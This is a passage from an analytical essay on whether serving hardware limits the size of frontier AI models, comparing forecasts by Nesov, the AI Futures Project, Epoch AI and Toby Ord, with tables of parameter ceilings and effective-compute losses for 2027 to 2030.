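A company that has the compute but lacks the racks can train a less sparse model. By Nesov's factors, the benefit of sparsity doubles from a sparsity of 8 to one of 30. When data is short, total parameters grow 3.2-fold over the same range. For a fixed amount of pretraining compute, this gives approximately

effective compute ∝ N_total^0.6

Cutting a model's total parameters by two thirds therefore reduces its effective compute by about half. The next table applies this formula to the serving ceilings above, with sizes in trillions of parameters. The unrestricted model has a sparsity of 30.

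| Year and hardware | Unrestricted size | Serving ceiling | Loss of total parameters | Loss of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, ordinary Rubin | 96 | 83 | 14% | 8% |
| 2028, ordinary Rubin | 240 | 83 | 65% | 47% |
| 2028, Rubin Ultra in Oberon racks | 240 | 111 | 54% | 37% |
| 2029, two-die Kyber | 650 | 221 | 66% | 48% |
| 2030, two-die Kyber | 790 | 221 | 72% | 53% |

The real losses are probably somewhat smaller. With the compute Nesov expects for 2028, a model with a sparsity of 8 would need about 630 trillion training tokens and one with a sparsity of 30 would need 900 trillion, so the data shortage would affect the less sparse model less. If the benefit of sparsity follows the older results that Pope cites, the 2028 loss on ordinary Rubin racks would be about a third rather than half.

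Halving effective compute delays models by the time a company needs to double its pretraining compute. Nesov expects pretraining compute to grow 3.9-fold a year up to 2028, which makes the delay about six months. He expects 2.2-fold growth a year afterwards, which makes it ten or eleven months. A serving limit that cuts effective compute by a given proportion would therefore delay models longer in 2029 or 2030 than in 2028.

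Running the larger model more slowly would avoid the loss of effective compute but lengthen reinforcement learning.

### Serving limits in the AI Futures forecasts

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will automate AI research. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to its scenario *AI 2027*, does consider serving hardware. Dean expected training runs to reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in early 2027, a year earlier than Nesov expects, and to produce a model with about 10 trillion active parameters.

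In Dean's analysis, memory limits how many copies of the model a company can run and how fast they run, but not the model's size. Dean imagines a custom inference chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory and 720 terabytes per second of bandwidth, which is almost as much memory as a whole Rubin rack and half its bandwidth. In FP4 the model takes 5 terabytes, so each chip could run 440 copies at 45 tokens per second. Ten chips could instead share one instance of the model and run ten copies at 1,350 tokens per second.

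This works because Dean converts sparse models into dense equivalents, so total parameters never enter the calculation. The forecast for early 2027 has research models averaging 230 steps per second. At that speed, one ordinary Rubin rack could read the weights of at most 12 trillion parameters per step, even with no KV cache. A dense model with 10 trillion parameters would fall just under that limit. A model with the same active parameters and a sparsity of 8 would have 80 trillion in total, and the rack could read its weights only about 35 times per second. Including total parameters would therefore make Dean's automated researchers several times slower, unless the company had much better chips.

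The effect on dates would be smaller, because larger models matter little in the later stages of the scenario. Dean assumes no large pretraining runs in 2027. Pretraining's share of training compute falls from 40% in 2026 to 5% at the end of 2027, and the best model shrinks from 10 trillion to 2 trillion parameters as training methods improve.

The project's newer model has no serving limit. It calculates progress from training compute, experiment compute and human and AI labour, and in most simulations most of the progress comes from software. Eli, one of its forecasters, lengthens his forecasts partly because the model leaves out data bottlenecks, but nobody makes a similar adjustment for serving. The summer 2026 update also mentions a rumoured "pretraining overhang" that might produce unusually fast progress in 2026, but does not explain the rumour. One speculative explanation is that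 companies gained compute faster than they gained racks for large models.

The AI Futures Project's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system that a leading company would value more than all its human software engineers. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the summer update moved the group's dates slightly earlier. A system that arrives in early 2028 would probably come from a model trained in 2027, and that model would lose only about 8% of its effective compute to the serving ceiling.

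Even the larger loss in 2028 would move the date little, because software accounts for so much of the progress in the group's model. In that model, effective compute grew about 10,000-fold in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. At that pace, a company makes up a factor of two in about two months. For comparison, when the group lowered its assumed growth in compute and staff in December 2025, its median date for a similar milestone moved by about a year.

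Serving limits matter more if the Automated Coder milestone comes late. One of the forecasters gives it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. In the slower cases, software has contributed less than expected, and the delay could approach the ten or eleven months calculated from pretraining compute alone.

### Serving limits in Epoch AI's forecasts

Epoch AI states its long-range forecasts in training compute. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the number of notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP will rise from 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030. If a serving limit led companies to spend the same compute on less sparse models, the models' quality would change but these counts would not.

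Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) examines how many tokens the world can serve from a model of fixed size. For a trillion-parameter model similar to Kimi K2.6, it estimates that Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips in use at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second, depending on request length. This capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand seems to grow about tenfold. Epoch AI expects the prices of large models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones.

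That supports the view that cost determines model size. If the active parameters of the largest models also grew 2.5-fold a year, as in Nesov's forecast to 2028, the token output of the same share of chips would grow only about 1.4-fold.

The analysis also suggests that Nesov's serving ceilings are too high. Epoch AI fitted its formulas to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5 and found that chips achieved only 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, with another 5 milliseconds of delay per step. Nesov assumes the full bandwidth. With Epoch AI's values, three tokens per step and no time at all for the KV cache, the ceilings would be:

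| Hardware | At 80 tokens per second | At 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Rubin | 27 trillion | 67 trillion |
| Kyber, two-die packages | 81 trillion | 200 trillion |
| Kyber, four-die packages | 160 trillion | 400 trillion |

Epoch AI thinks the lower speed is the minimum users will accept, and its spot checks found GPT-5.5 running at about 30 to 35 tokens per second. At the lower speed, the ceilings are slightly below Nesov's. At 80 tokens per second, no version of Kyber could serve the 240-trillion-parameter model, and pretraining compute would not become the tighter limit in 2028.

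The 30% figure may be too low for very large models. It includes time that chips spend exchanging data. Epoch AI's uncorrected formulas were also closer to the measurements in runs with high throughput, and a chip that reads far more weights per step may come closer to its rated speed. But even at 60%, the ceilings at 80 tokens per second would only double.

### Toby Ord and the slowdown in pretraining

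Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, argues that serving limits have contributed directly to a slowdown in pretraining. He accepts that the scaling laws may still hold, but says that since GPT-4 companies have increased pretraining compute by less than threefold a year, down from more than tenfold, and have gained less from each increase. He estimates that pretraining now contributes about half as much to AI progress as it did before GPT-4.

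In a forum discussion, a commenter cited Nesov's work to argue that the stall in pretraining scaling was only temporary. Ord replied that the difficulty of serving large models economically helps explain the stall and is not evidence against it. He left open whether the stall is temporary.

If a lack of suitable racks caused much of the slump in pretraining, then pretraining should have started to contribute more in 2026, and a forecast that extended the slump would put future capabilities too late. In that case, a second slowdown could follow in 2028 if the Kyber racks are late. If cost caused the slump, the recovery would be gradual. Ord also suspects that developers have already used the best text, which new racks would not fix.

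### Better post-training and new methods

Progress in post-training would weaken all three forecasts of model size, because companies could improve their models without enlarging them. It would also strengthen the case for small models, which are cheaper to train by reinforcement learning. Kokotajlo expects the recent rapid growth of reinforcement learning to slow once it takes most of the training compute. Pretraining would then become more attractive again.

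How far post-training can replace pretraining is unclear. In 2025, Nesov pointed to experiments in which reinforcement learning made models more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but the original models solved more problems when both were allowed up to several hundred attempts. This result suggested that reinforcement learning mostly brought out abilities the models already had. The experiments used little training by present standards, so they are weak evidence about models of 2028.

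More efficient pretraining would raise effective compute under either limit. A company limited by its racks would benefit most from methods that improve a model without increasing its total size, while one limited by cost would try to use fewer active parameters.

Some new designs would change the limits. A looped transformer, for example, passes each token through the same layers more than once. With two passes, the chips generally have to read the weights twice per step, which roughly halves the serving ceiling. Training also takes about twice as much arithmetic per parameter, which reduces the compute-optimal size by less than half. A successful looped model would therefore make serving hardware more likely to be the tighter limit, even though it would have fewer parameters than the models in any of these forecasts.
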